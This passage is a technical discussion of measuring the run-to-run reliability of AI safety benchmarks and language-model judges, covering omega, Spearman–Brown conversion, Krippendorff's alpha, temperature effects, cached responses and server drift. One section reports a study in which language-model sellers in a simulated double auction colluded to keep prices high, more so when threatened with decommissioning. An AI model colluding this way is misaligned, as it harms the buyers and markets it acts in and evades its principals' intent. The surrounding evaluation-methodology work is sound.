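The choice of which models to include matters as much as their number. With an error variance of 4 squared points, as in the earlier example, reliability depends on the spread of the models' true scores as follows:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 / (100 + 4) | 0.96 |
| 5 points | 25 / (25 + 4) | 0.86 |
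| 2 points | 4 / (4 + 4) | 0.50 |
| 1 point | 1 / (1 + 4) | 0.20 |

A single unusual model can produce most of this effect. Suppose nine frontier models have true unsafe rates averaging 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the reliability is 0.50. If the tester adds one old model with an unsafe rate of 45%, the variance of the true scores rises from 4 to about 148. The reliability rises to 0.97, although the test measures the nine frontier models no more precisely than before.

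The same applies when the rows are items. A set that mixes requests the model always refuses with requests it always answers has high reliability across runs. If the model refuses every item in every run, the scores have no variance and omega is undefined, even though the model is perfectly consistent.

If the error variance is the same in both groups, a tester can convert a reliability from one group of models to another:

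new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) × (old observed variance / new observed variance)

For example, the mixed leaderboard in the table above has a reliability of 0.96 and an observed variance of 104. If its frontier models have an observed variance of 8, their reliability is 1 − 0.0385 × (104/8), or 0.50.

However, error variance often differs, because yes/no labels are noisiest when a harmful response is as likely as not. With 400 items that each have a 50% chance of a harmful response, the standard deviation between runs is 2.5 points. With a 1% chance on each item, it is 0.5 points. The lower noise doesn't make safe models easier to tell apart, because the differences between them shrink even faster.

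The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives a formula for reliability at a given level of the models' underlying tendency, called conditional reliability. The test's information, I, is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items, where P is the probability of a particular response at that level. The conditional reliability is 1 − 1/(I × σ²), where σ² is the variance of the models' tendencies, measured in log-odds. If σ² is 1, the 400 items have a reliability of 0.99 for models with a 50% chance of a harmful response on each item, and 0.75 for models with a 1% chance. With 100 items at 1%, it falls to about zero. A benchmark can therefore have high overall reliability and still be nearly useless for comparing the safest models.

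Anand found that the share of score variance due to differences between systems can drop sharply when only strong models are compared, though the benchmarks measured response quality, not safety. On a set of items chosen for their ability to separate systems, the share was 16.6% of the variance in individual scores across the full panel, which ranged from 2024 models to current ones, and 1.9% among ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard, it fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%, so some items still separate strong models. But neighbouring systems in the top ten differed by an average of just 0.010 to 0.013 points on a five-point scale, and a single judge would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time.

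A reliability coefficient from a broad leaderboard is therefore the wrong number to quote when comparing two close frontier models. Suppose their true unsafe rates are 2 points apart and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The worse model will appear safer in 24% of comparisons, whether the leaderboard's reliability is 0.96 or 0.50. The tester could calculate the coefficient from frontier models alone, but there are few of them, so the estimate would be imprecise. With ten models and two passes of the benchmark, an observed correlation of 0.50 between passes has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.86.

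## Estimating omega from repeated runs

To estimate omega for run-to-run noise, a tester fixes the model version, the wording of each item, the system prompt, the temperature, the judge and the judge's instructions, so that only the randomness in the responses varies. She collects K fresh responses to each item, has the judge score each response once, and enters the scores in a table with one row per item and one column per run.

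Every run has to sample new responses. Some evaluation software stores responses and reuses them when a prompt is repeated, which makes the scores identical across runs and gives a meaningless omega of 1. Each response also needs its own conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The tester should also compare the average unsafe rate of each run, because omega would not reflect a change to the model that raised or lowered all the scores in a run.

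The judge's inconsistency adds to the noise in this table because each new response gets a new judgment. To measure the judge alone, the tester saves one response to each item and has the judge score it K times. In the resulting table, each row is a response and each column is a run of the judge.

The next step is to fit the one-factor model. Because the runs are interchangeable, the tester can set the loadings equal, which turns omega into alpha, or skip the factor model and use a simpler formula:

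ω = 1 − (average variance within items / K) / (variance of the item averages)

For the hypothetical model that is uncertain about 100 of 400 items, the true variance was 0.047 and the noise variance was 0.0625. With five runs, the noise in an item's average has a variance of 0.0625 / 5 = 0.0125, and the averages have a variance of about 0.047 + 0.0125 = 0.0594. Omega is 1 − 0.0125 / 0.0594, or 0.79.

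A confidence interval shows how much omega depends on the particular items in the table. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws 400 items at random from the 400, allowing repeats and keeping each item's five scores together, then recalculates omega. It repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Adding items narrows the interval much more than adding runs does. With normally distributed scores, five runs and an omega of 0.80, a standard formula gives an interval from 0.70 to 0.88 for 50 items and from 0.77 to 0.83 for 400.

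The tester should report omega with its interval, the number of rows and K, because readers need K to work out how consistent a single run is.

### Converting between numbers of runs

Suppose each run has true variance T and error variance E, so that a single run has a reliability of ρ₁ = T / (T + E). When a tester adds up K runs, the true parts are identical and reinforce each other, so the true variance of the sum is K²T. The errors are independent, so their variance is only KE. The reliability of the sum is:

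ρ_K = K²T / (K²T + KE) = KT / (KT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

ρ_K = Kρ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ₁)

Solving for ρ₁ converts a published omega back to the reliability of a single run:

ρ₁ = ρ_K / (K − (K − 1)ρ_K)

The formula also applies to test length. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, a 50-item benchmark has a reliability of 0.80, which would rise to 0.89 if the benchmark were lengthened to 100 similar items and to 0.94 at 200.

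The same omega can describe very different levels of consistency, depending on the number of runs behind it:

| Omega of the sum | Single run, if K = 3 | Single run, if K = 10 | Single run, if K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.023 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The reliability of a single run is also the correlation between any two runs. An omega of 0.90 from three runs means that two runs largely agree about which items are risky, but the same omega from 100 runs means that two runs hardly agree and only the average of many runs is consistent.

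A tester can also use the formula to decide how many runs to do. The hypothetical model has a single-run reliability of 0.43, so three runs give a reliability of 0.69, five give 0.79, and it takes 12 to reach 0.90. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes another 13 or 14 runs, because each run adds less than the one before.

The conversion assumes that the runs are equivalent and that omega describes their unweighted sum. Runs with identical settings should be equivalent, but whether omega describes the unweighted sum depends on what the software calculates.

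### The first use on language-model judges

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, appear to have been the first to apply omega to repeated runs of a language-model judge. Researchers usually check a judge against human labels or other judges, but neither check shows whether the judge would repeat its own verdict. In a preliminary test, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty ran three judges 100 times each on the same questions. Agreement between the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 across the runs, which they took as a sign that this measure is too unstable to use. But half of the values fell between 0.395 and 0.469, so the wide range comes from a minority of unusual runs.

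The main experiment used one question picked at random from each category of three benchmarks, 55 questions in all. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning problems, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and MT-Bench contains open-ended conversations. Five small models answered every question. Each judge then saw the five responses, labelled A to E in random order, and named the letter of the best one. The order differed between questions but stayed the same across runs, so any effect it had on a particular question counts as signal.

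The judges were Starling-LM-7B-beta, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-1.1-7b-it, which ranked between 65th and 98th on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at the time. They are far weaker than the judges in current safety evaluations. Each one judged every question 100 times at each of five temperatures, for a total of 82,500 judgments. In the data, the questions were the rows and the 100 runs were the columns.

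Above temperature zero, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The highest and lowest of these temperatures show the pattern:

| Judge | Temperature | BBH | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling | 1.0 | 0.702 | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| Starling | 0.25 | 0.677 | 0.598 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 0.712 | 0.632 | 0.590 |
| Llama 3 | 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.533 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.723 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
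| Gemma 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.803 | 0.770 | 0.637 |

At temperature zero, omega was exactly 1 for every judge and benchmark, because all the columns were the same.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty compared these values with a common rule of thumb that calls a reliability above 0.9 excellent, 0.6 to 0.7 questionable and anything below 0.5 unacceptable. They concluded that the reliability of these judges is a major concern. But the rule of thumb doesn't account for the number of runs. A judge whose runs correlate at only 0.1 would have an omega of 0.92 over 100 runs and count as excellent.

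If the published value of 0.70 were the reliability of a sum of 100 equivalent runs, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a single run a reliability of only 0.023. The full published range, 0.42 to 0.80, would correspond to single-run reliabilities of 0.007 to 0.039. The letter a judge chose for each question in one run would then be almost useless for predicting its choices in the next.

That is hard to believe, especially at low temperatures. The prompt required the judge to give the letter before the explanation, so the temperature acts almost directly on the choice of letter. Suppose a judge prefers A to B by 60% to 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, the software raises both probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, giving 84% to 16%. Lower temperatures should therefore make the judge more consistent and raise omega. Gemma follows this pattern, but Llama 3's omega is lower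 at 0.25 than at 1.0 on all three benchmarks. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty inferred that each combination of judge and task has its own ideal temperature. A simpler explanation is that something other than run-to-run noise affects the coefficient.

All three judges had a lower omega on SQuAD than on BBH at every temperature above zero. The study's explanation is that choosing among several good answers is difficult. This is plausible, because all five responses were correct on the typical SQuAD question, while none were on the typical BBH question. However, the study assumes that every question has a single best response. Where responses are tied, a change in the judge's choice reflects the tie and is not really a fault in the judge.

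They also found that the more reliable a judge was, the lower it ranked on Chatbot Arena, and suggested that optimising a model for performance may make it less reliable. With three judges, an exact reversal like this happens by chance one time in six. Starling and Llama 3 were also nearly tied, averaging 0.70 and 0.69 on BBH across the four temperatures above zero.

In the study's last experiment, the judges had an easier task. Vicuna-7B answered factual questions from the Head-to-Tail benchmark, and the judges saw the right answer and marked each response correct or incorrect. Omega was between 0.989 and 0.990 for all three judges. They marked about 4% of the responses correct on average, with a standard error of less than 0.04 percentage points.

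If 0.99 is the reliability of a 100-run sum, a single run has a reliability of 0.50. With 4% of responses marked correct, two runs would then disagree on about 4% of the labels, but a response marked correct in one run would have only a 52% chance of being marked correct in the next. The accuracy score hardly moves because most of the changes cancel. This would be a serious problem for anyone using single labels, for example to find the few responses where a model gave dangerous help, and neither the 0.99 nor the stable average shows it.

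### Letters are not numbers

Omega requires numbers, but the judges in the main experiment produced letters, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty do not say how they converted them. The obvious method, coding A to E as 1 to 5, is as arbitrary as any other assignment of numbers. The letters do not represent increasing amounts of anything, and because of the random order, a letter has no fixed meaning from one question to the next.

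The numbers used to code the answers can greatly change the estimated reliability. Suppose a judge always picks B on half of the questions, and on the other half picks A or C with equal probability. With A, B and C coded as 1, 2 and 3, the average score is 2 on every question, so there are no true differences between questions and the reliability is 0. If the tester instead codes the same answers with A as 1, C as 2 and B as 3, the averages become 1.5 and 3. The true variance is then 0.5625 and the noise variance averages 0.125, so a single run has a reliability of 0.82, and 100 runs have an omega of 0.998.

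The coding makes no difference at the extremes. A judge that always repeats its answers has an omega of 1 under any coding that gives each letter a different number, as long as it doesn't choose the same letter for every question. A judge that picks at random, regardless of the question, has a true reliability of 0. Between these extremes, omega depends partly on the arbitrary choice of coding, and all the published values above temperature zero in the main experiment are in that range. The correct/incorrect task avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes, and coding them with any two different numbers gives the same correlations.

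When a judge failed to name a letter, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty put the response into a sixth category, "Non Response". They describe their omegas as upper bounds because this category hides differences between failures. Combining the failures does make a judge look more consistent. But calculating omega also requires assigning the category a number, and that number can raise or lower omega, so the published values aren't necessarily upper bounds.

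One solution is to give each response its own row in the table, with a 1 in each cell if the judge chose that response in that run and a 0 if it did not. In the three-letter example, a single run then has a reliability of 0.625 whatever the letters are called. The rows from one question are not independent, because choosing one response rules out the others, so the bootstrap should resample whole questions.

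Another solution is to use a coefficient designed for categories. Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, compares the disagreement between repeated labels with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when the labels always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the example, two runs disagree on a quarter of the questions on average. Half of the labels in the whole table are B, a quarter are A, and a quarter are C, so two labels drawn at random would disagree 62.5% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25 / 0.625, or 0.6, under either coding.

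Krippendorff's alpha lets the tester choose how to measure disagreement. Every disagreement counts equally when the labels are unordered, as they are if a safety evaluation's judge names the policy that a response violates. If the labels are ordered, such as refusal, partial help and compliance, a disagreement between neighbouring labels can count for less. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing data, unlike the better-known Cohen's kappa.

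### Too few rows and an unnamed omega

The main experiment also had too few rows. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty calculated omega separately for each benchmark, so each value comes from a matrix with 100 columns but only some of the 55 questions as rows. MT-Bench has eight categories, and one question from each gives eight rows.

A table with 100 columns has 4,950 correlations between pairs of columns, and eight rows are too few to estimate them separately. Maximum likelihood in its usual form fails whenever there are more columns than rows, because it has to invert the correlation matrix, which then has no inverse. Least squares still returns an answer, but it depends heavily on chance, because with eight rows the correlation between two unrelated columns has a standard error of about 0.38.

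Setting the loadings equal would make the calculation possible, but it wouldn't make up for the missing questions. For normally distributed scores, an omega of 0.60 from eight rows and 100 columns has a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.90. Starling's omega on MT-Bench was 0.46, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.25, and we can't infer anything about the effect of temperature from differences of this size.

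It is also unclear which omega the study reports. The paper gives the general one-factor formula, which includes a term for error covariances, and assumes uncorrelated errors. But the calculation used a Python package whose documentation, PyPI's *reliabiliPy*, lists several coefficients, including omega total and omega hierarchical. The package calculates them with the Schmid–Leiman solution, which fits several factors and then divides the shared variance between a general factor that influences all the columns and group factors that each influence some of them. Omega total counts variance from both kinds of factor as true variance, while omega hierarchical counts only variance from the general factor. Personality Project's *omega {psych}*, an R function that the package gives as a reference, fits three factors by default.

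Identical runs have no real group factors, so any that appear come from chance patterns in the correlations, which are common with so few rows. If these factors absorb some of the variance that the runs share, omega hierarchical will be too low. This could explain why fairly consistent judges, with an omega total close to 1, received values between 0.42 and 0.80. The paper does not specify which omega coefficient it reports, so this is a guess. If it is right, the Spearman–Brown conversion does not apply to those values, and the single-run reliability of 0.023 is an artefact.

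The study therefore gives little information about how consistent its judges were, but its procedure is still useful. A tester would avoid most of these problems by repeating it with several hundred rows, a handful of runs, and scores that are real numbers or yes/no labels.

### Later checks of judges against themselves

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used omega in this way to check a safety evaluation in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. They simulated a metals market in which language models acted as five buyers and five sellers, and tested whether the sellers would cooperate to keep prices high. In every round, GPT-4.1-mini read each seller's private reasoning and scored it from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (a great deal). These scores were part of the evidence that sellers collude more when they can send each other messages.

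The test of the judge used 500 rounds drawn at random from 11,250, with ten judgments of each at a temperature of 0.1, the same setting as in the main experiments. Omega was 0.996, Cronbach's alpha was 0.995, and Krippendorff's alpha, adjusted for ordered scores, was 0.948.

Most of the gap between the omega of 0.996 and the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.948 comes from the number of runs. Omega describes the reliability of the sum of ten judgments, while Krippendorff's alpha describes the agreement between single ones. The Spearman–Brown formula converts an omega of 0.996 from ten runs to 0.96 for one run, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.995 to 0.95, close to Krippendorff's 0.948. The main experiments used one judgment per seller in each round, so the relevant value is about 0.95, which is still high.

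This study has 50 rows for every column, and its scores have a natural order. Agrawal and colleagues used the same package and say that it fits a single factor to polychoric correlations, which estimate how the continuous tendencies behind ordered labels are related. Neither step appears in the package's documentation. The discrepancy hardly matters when the judgments are nearly identical, because every version of omega is then close to 1, but it could matter more elsewhere. The software guide *reliability measures* warns that calculations using polychoric correlations can fail when a category contains very few observations, and harmful labels are often that rare in safety evaluations.

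The judge's omega would probably be somewhat lower within a single experimental condition. The rounds came from experiments designed to produce different amounts of collusion, and large differences between rounds raise reliability. For example, sellers whose chief executive threatened to decommission them had very high coordination scores from the start. The study gives no interval for omega. Each trading session lasted 30 rounds, so the 11,250 rounds came from at most 375 sessions, and a bootstrap should resample whole sessions.

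Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much lower consistency using Krippendorff's alpha alone. They ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3 32B. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

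They tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in the coefficient. This is expected because extra runs only make an estimate of single-run agreement more precise, whereas omega rises with every run added to the total. For yes/no labels, Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as single-run reliability, so we can put the SummaC values directly into the Spearman–Brown formula. Over 100 runs, Llama 3.1's alpha of 0.33 gives an omega of 0.98. Even the least consistent judge in this study would therefore score far above the 0.42 to 0.80 that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty reported. The judges and tasks differed, but the size of the gap is another reason to doubt that those values describe a sum of 100 runs.

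Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the SummaC verdicts with human labels. Qwen 3's single-run accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, was 79.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points between runs. Llama 3.1's was 59.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.06 points. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.5 points for the three judges. Turning off sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which they describe as a trade-off between consistency and performance. But for each judge, the drop was no larger than the standard deviation between single runs, so it could easily be chance.

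A judge's consistency also depends on what it is rating. In a third benchmark, where the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen judges were highly consistent about coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent about fluency. A judge's measured reliability on one safety question, such as whether a response is harmful, therefore may not hold for another, such as how much practical help the response gives.

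Identical reruns also do not measure how sensitive the judge is to the form of the material it grades. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at RAND built the *Judge Reliability Harness*, a tool that changes the wording, length or formatting of that material while keeping its meaning. They tested four judges on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents. No judge was reliable in every setting, and even formatting changes could cause errors.

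## Where sampled outputs break the assumptions about error

Repeated runs of a language model fit omega's assumptions about error better than repeated tests of people do. A person who retakes a test remembers some of the questions. A model that receives the same request in a new conversation has no memory of its first response, and the software draws new random numbers for the second. If the model, input, settings and serving conditions are identical, the responses are independent draws from one distribution, so the columns of scores, one for each run, have equal loadings and uncorrelated errors.

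The random numbers have to be new each time. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, its service picks a random seed by default, and a fixed seed makes identical responses likely but not certain. A tester who uses the same seed for every run therefore gets nearly identical columns. If she changes the seed between runs but uses the same one for every item in a run, the columns differ, but the items in a run may share random numbers, which can make their errors rise and fall together. Omega doesn't change when every row shifts by the same amount, so it would not reflect the extra noise that these shared errors add to the run's average score.

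### Noise concentrates on borderline items

Suppose a model has probability p of giving a harmful response to an item, and the judge records 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The item's true score is p, and the variance of the error in a single label is p(1 − p). The variance is zero for an item the model always refuses and largest for one it answers half the time.

| Chance of a harmful response | Error variance | Two runs disagree | Label changes within 5 runs | Label changes within 20 runs |
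|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 9.5% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 32% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Omega still works when the size of the errors depends on p. The errors average zero at every value of p, so they are uncorrelated with it. The variance of the labels is therefore Var(p) plus the average of p(1 − p), and the ratio of true to total variance is still correct for the items as a group. The Spearman–Brown formula also still works, because adding runs reduces the error in every item's average by the same proportion.

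A single error size does not work for all items. The hypothetical model that always refuses 300 items and complies half the time with the other 100 has an average error variance of 0.0625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25. No item has that standard deviation, because the correct value is 0 for the 300 items and 0.5 for the 100.

A tester can estimate the noise on each item as K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of the item's K runs labeled harmful. The tester can then average these estimates over groups of similar items. The estimate for a single item is poor when K is small. An item with a 5% chance of a harmful response has a 77% chance of five harmless ones in a row, so five harmless labels don't show that the model will always refuse.

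In Larsen's refusal study, noise was uneven across requests, with 18% to 28% of them changing label somewhere in their 20 responses. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share the most common label. For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of all requests were unstable, compared with 89.3% of those for copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm. (The topic figures are approximate, because topics were assigned by keyword matching and the published shares add up to slightly more unstable requests than the total.) Within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. This follows from the formula when most compliance rates are below 50%, because p(1 − p) rises with p over that range.

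The 18% to 28% combines four temperatures, so it does not measure run-to-run noise alone. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of requests changed label across the five seeds. These figures also depend on the number of seeds. As the table shows, an item with a 5% chance of a harmful response changes label in 23% of five-run tests and 64% of 20-run tests. A published flip rate should therefore be reported with the number of runs, as omega should.

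Omega counts the variation on borderline items as error, but a safety tester may care more about that variation than about the average. Larsen saw at least one fully compliant response for 454 combinations of model and request. For half of these, a user who kept repeating the request could expect to succeed within about two attempts.

When harmful responses are rare, the correlations between runs depend on a few items. Suppose two runs of 400 items each produce four harmful responses. If the runs have none of those items in common, their correlation is −0.01. One shared item raises it to 0.24, two to 0.49 and three to 0.75. Unequal counts also limit the correlation. If one run has two harmful responses and the other has eight, it can't exceed 0.50, even if both items from the first run are also harmful in the second. A model that averages two harmful responses per run, spread over many items,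 will produce none in about one run in seven. The scores from such a run have no variance, so their correlations with other runs are undefined.

Omega is not always low when harmful responses are rare. If 2% of items have a 50% chance of a harmful response and the rest have none, a single run has a reliability of 0.49. If every item has a 1% chance, the benchmark score is the same on average, but the reliability is zero because the items don't differ. The tester can show how much omega depends on a few items by reporting the number of harmful responses in each run and bootstrapping over items.

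### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, every run should be identical. Omega is then exactly 1 if scores differ between items and undefined if all items have the same score. Omega at this setting does not measure how consistent the model is at the temperature its users get. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's omegas of 1 arose this way, though they set the temperature to machine epsilon, a tiny number used in place of zero because the sampling formula divides by the temperature.

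Even at temperature zero, real columns are not quite identical. Larsen found that between 4.9% (Gemma 3 12B) and 12.0% (Qwen 3 8B) of requests changed label across five seeds. Some of these changes came from the judge, which gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 Qwen 2.5 requests with identical responses (5.8%). At that rate, the judge alone would have changed the labels of about 51 of the 876 requests, compared with the 81 that did change, although responses that vary may be harder or easier to judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to one of the 643 requests with identical responses.

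The rest of the variation comes from the way servers process requests in batches. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation at temperature zero to this. The lab concluded, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, that almost all hosted models give different responses to identical requests mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, varies. It wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical output, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this slowdown may be why operators mostly use such methods only for debugging and verification. Testers who use a commercial service can therefore expect some variation.

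This variation also falls mainly on borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the change in a word's probability between identical computations was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some safety judges changed their vote between runs when asked at temperature zero which of two responses was safer. It attributes these changes to near-ties, which may mean only that the two responses are about equally safe. Omega at temperature zero therefore depends mostly on how many near-ties the item set contains.

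Even a few changes can lower omega a lot if harmful labels are rare. For yes/no labels, with D the share of items on which two runs disagree and m the share of labels that are harmful, the reliability of a single run is:

ρ₁ = 1 − D / [2m(1 − m)]

If two runs disagree on 2% of items, the reliability is 0.89 when 10% of labels are harmful, but only 0.49 when 2% are.

A tester may also believe that the temperature is zero when it is not. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool calls its pass/fail grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. Borderline items then switched between pass and fail across 20 otherwise identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50%, the maximum for a pass/fail label.

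Setting the temperature to zero reduced verdict changes but didn't eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls using two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict, even when a further setting forced the model to take the most likely word every time. Temperature zero therefore doesn't guarantee a repeatable verdict, though seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how often verdicts change across a whole evaluation.

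Testers cannot set the temperature to zero on some newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values cause an error. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default value of 1. Such errors stop the evaluation, but OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester using that service could record a temperature of zero for responses that the model sampled at its default.

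Omega scores for old and new models are hard to compare when the models are run at different temperatures. If a tester runs an old model at temperature zero and a new one at its default, the old model's omega will be close to 1 and the new one's will be lower, even if the two are equally consistent under the same settings. Running both models several times at their default temperatures makes the comparison fairer.

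A judge can still rank items well at a higher temperature, even though its scores are noisier. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended levels stayed at about 0.88. This was an easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and averaging five scores removes much of the noise. A single score at temperature 1.0 would be much less useful for separating responses of similar quality.

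### Copied responses

Copied responses violate the assumption of uncorrelated errors because they share all of their error. In Anand's study of benchmark scores, the service that passed requests to the models reused stored responses, so at first 99.8% of the repeated measurements were exact copies and the estimated run-to-run variance was zero.

Partial copying is harder to notice because the result looks plausible. If a share c of the repeated responses are copies, the apparent reliability of a single run becomes:

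apparent ρ₁ = ρ₁ + c(1 − ρ₁)

The hypothetical model with a single-run reliability of 0.43 would appear to have 0.71 if half of the repeats were copies.

Anand found the copies by logging the identifier that comes with each response, since a stored response keeps its original identifier. Testers can also compare the texts, because two long responses sampled at a temperature of 1 will almost never match word for word, although two short refusals often will. A tester who finds copies has to turn off the storage and collect the responses again, because no statistical correction can recover the missing variation.

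### Errors that some runs share

If a provider updates a model between the second and third runs, the first two runs share the old version's quirks on particular items, so their errors are correlated. The earlier three-column example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, shows the effect.

Suppose the errors in the first two columns have a covariance of 0.15. The loadings and error variances are unchanged, so the common part of the total still has a variance of 4.41 and the separate errors still add up to 1.51. The covariance adds 2 × 0.15 = 0.30:

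ω = 4.41 / (4.41 + 1.51 + 0.30) = 0.71

The tester sees only the correlations. The correlation between the first two columns has risen from 0.56 to 0.71, and the others are still 0.48 and 0.42. If she fits one factor with uncorrelated errors, the squared loading of the first column is 0.71 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.81, so the loading appears to be 0.90 instead of 0.80. The second column's estimated loading rises to 0.79 and the third's falls to 0.53. The three loadings sum to 2.22, the square of that sum is 4.94, and omega appears to be 4.94 / 6.22 = 0.79.

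The fitted model therefore attributes 21% of the variance to error when the correct share is 29%. Cronbach's alpha has the same problem and gives 0.78. The model also fits perfectly, because three loadings can reproduce any three correlations like these.

A fourth column can reveal the error. If it has a loading of 0.6 and an independent error, its correlations with the first three are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.36. Under a one-factor model, splitting the four columns into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair should give the same product for every split. Here, pairing column 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives 0.71 × 0.36 = 0.256, while the other two pairings give 0.202. Something besides the factor must connect columns 1 and 2 or columns 3 and 4.

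This check fails if all the columns share the error equally. When the loadings are equal, as they are for repeated runs, an equal covariance between every pair of errors can't be distinguished from a stronger factor, and adding more runs under the same conditions wouldn't separate the two.

### Drift between sessions

A tester can check for model updates and other changes over time by collecting several runs in each of two or more sessions and comparing agreement within sessions to agreement between them. If nothing has changed, the two should be about equal. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) made this comparison in an audit of model judges that logged 52,988 attempted requests. The main results on drift come from just 100 requests, repeated many times, so the sample is much smaller than the number of attempts suggests. In each request, the judge had to rank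 ten solutions to an arithmetic problem.

They made the comparison because an earlier test had failed. When they sent the same 100 requests again a day later, identical to the byte, the judge gave the same ranking for only 78, below the minimum of 99 they had set in advance. The response metadata, such as the model's name, hadn't changed.

They first suspected that something had changed overnight, so they repeated the requests in five passes on each of two days. Two passes gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of requests when run on the same day and 80.0% when run on different days. A second round, over five more days, gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Waiting a day therefore added almost no noise beyond what already existed between passes on the same day. This suggests that runs from neighbouring days can serve as interchangeable columns when calculating omega, at least if the provider doesn't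 change the model.

In the second round, however, same-day agreement was 78.0% on one day and between 80.0% and 82.5% on the others, and Zhu and Zhang found nothing that would have identified the noisier day in advance. A noisier day is not a serious problem for omega, because the one-factor model allows each column its own error variance. But a tester who collects all her runs on one day could get an omega that is slightly too high or too low for other days.

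The agreement figures also understate the judge's consistency. Swapping two neighbouring solutions changes only one of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten, but the whole ranking then counts as different. In the original 100 repeats, the judge put 98.6% of pairs in the same order and chose the same best solution 95% of the time.

Tests with four providers gave median same-day agreement from 74% to 88%, and none showed a difference between days. Only two of the four returned a fingerprint, a code meant to identify the system version behind a response. OpenAI returned 19 different codes during one day's passes, and responses with matching codes agreed no more often than the rest. DeepSeek's code never changed, but its rankings still matched only 88% of the time. Logging the fingerprint can help explain a change, but detecting one requires repeating a fixed set of items in every session.

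Zhu and Zhang also tested the effect of load on their own server, using routines designed to be unaffected by batch size. The share of valid rankings that differed between passes rose from 1.28% when the server was otherwise idle to 10.75% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Heavy load can therefore cause about as much disagreement as they saw from commercial services, although they don't claim it is the cause there.

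Server load can also create shared errors. If a tester sends all five copies of an item at the same moment, the server may process them in the same batch, with the same rounding errors. The five responses will then agree more often than responses collected at different times, and omega will be too high. The effect is probably tiny at normal temperatures, where sampling noise is much larger, but at temperature zero rounding may be the only source of variation. Finishing one full pass through the items before starting the next avoids the problem.

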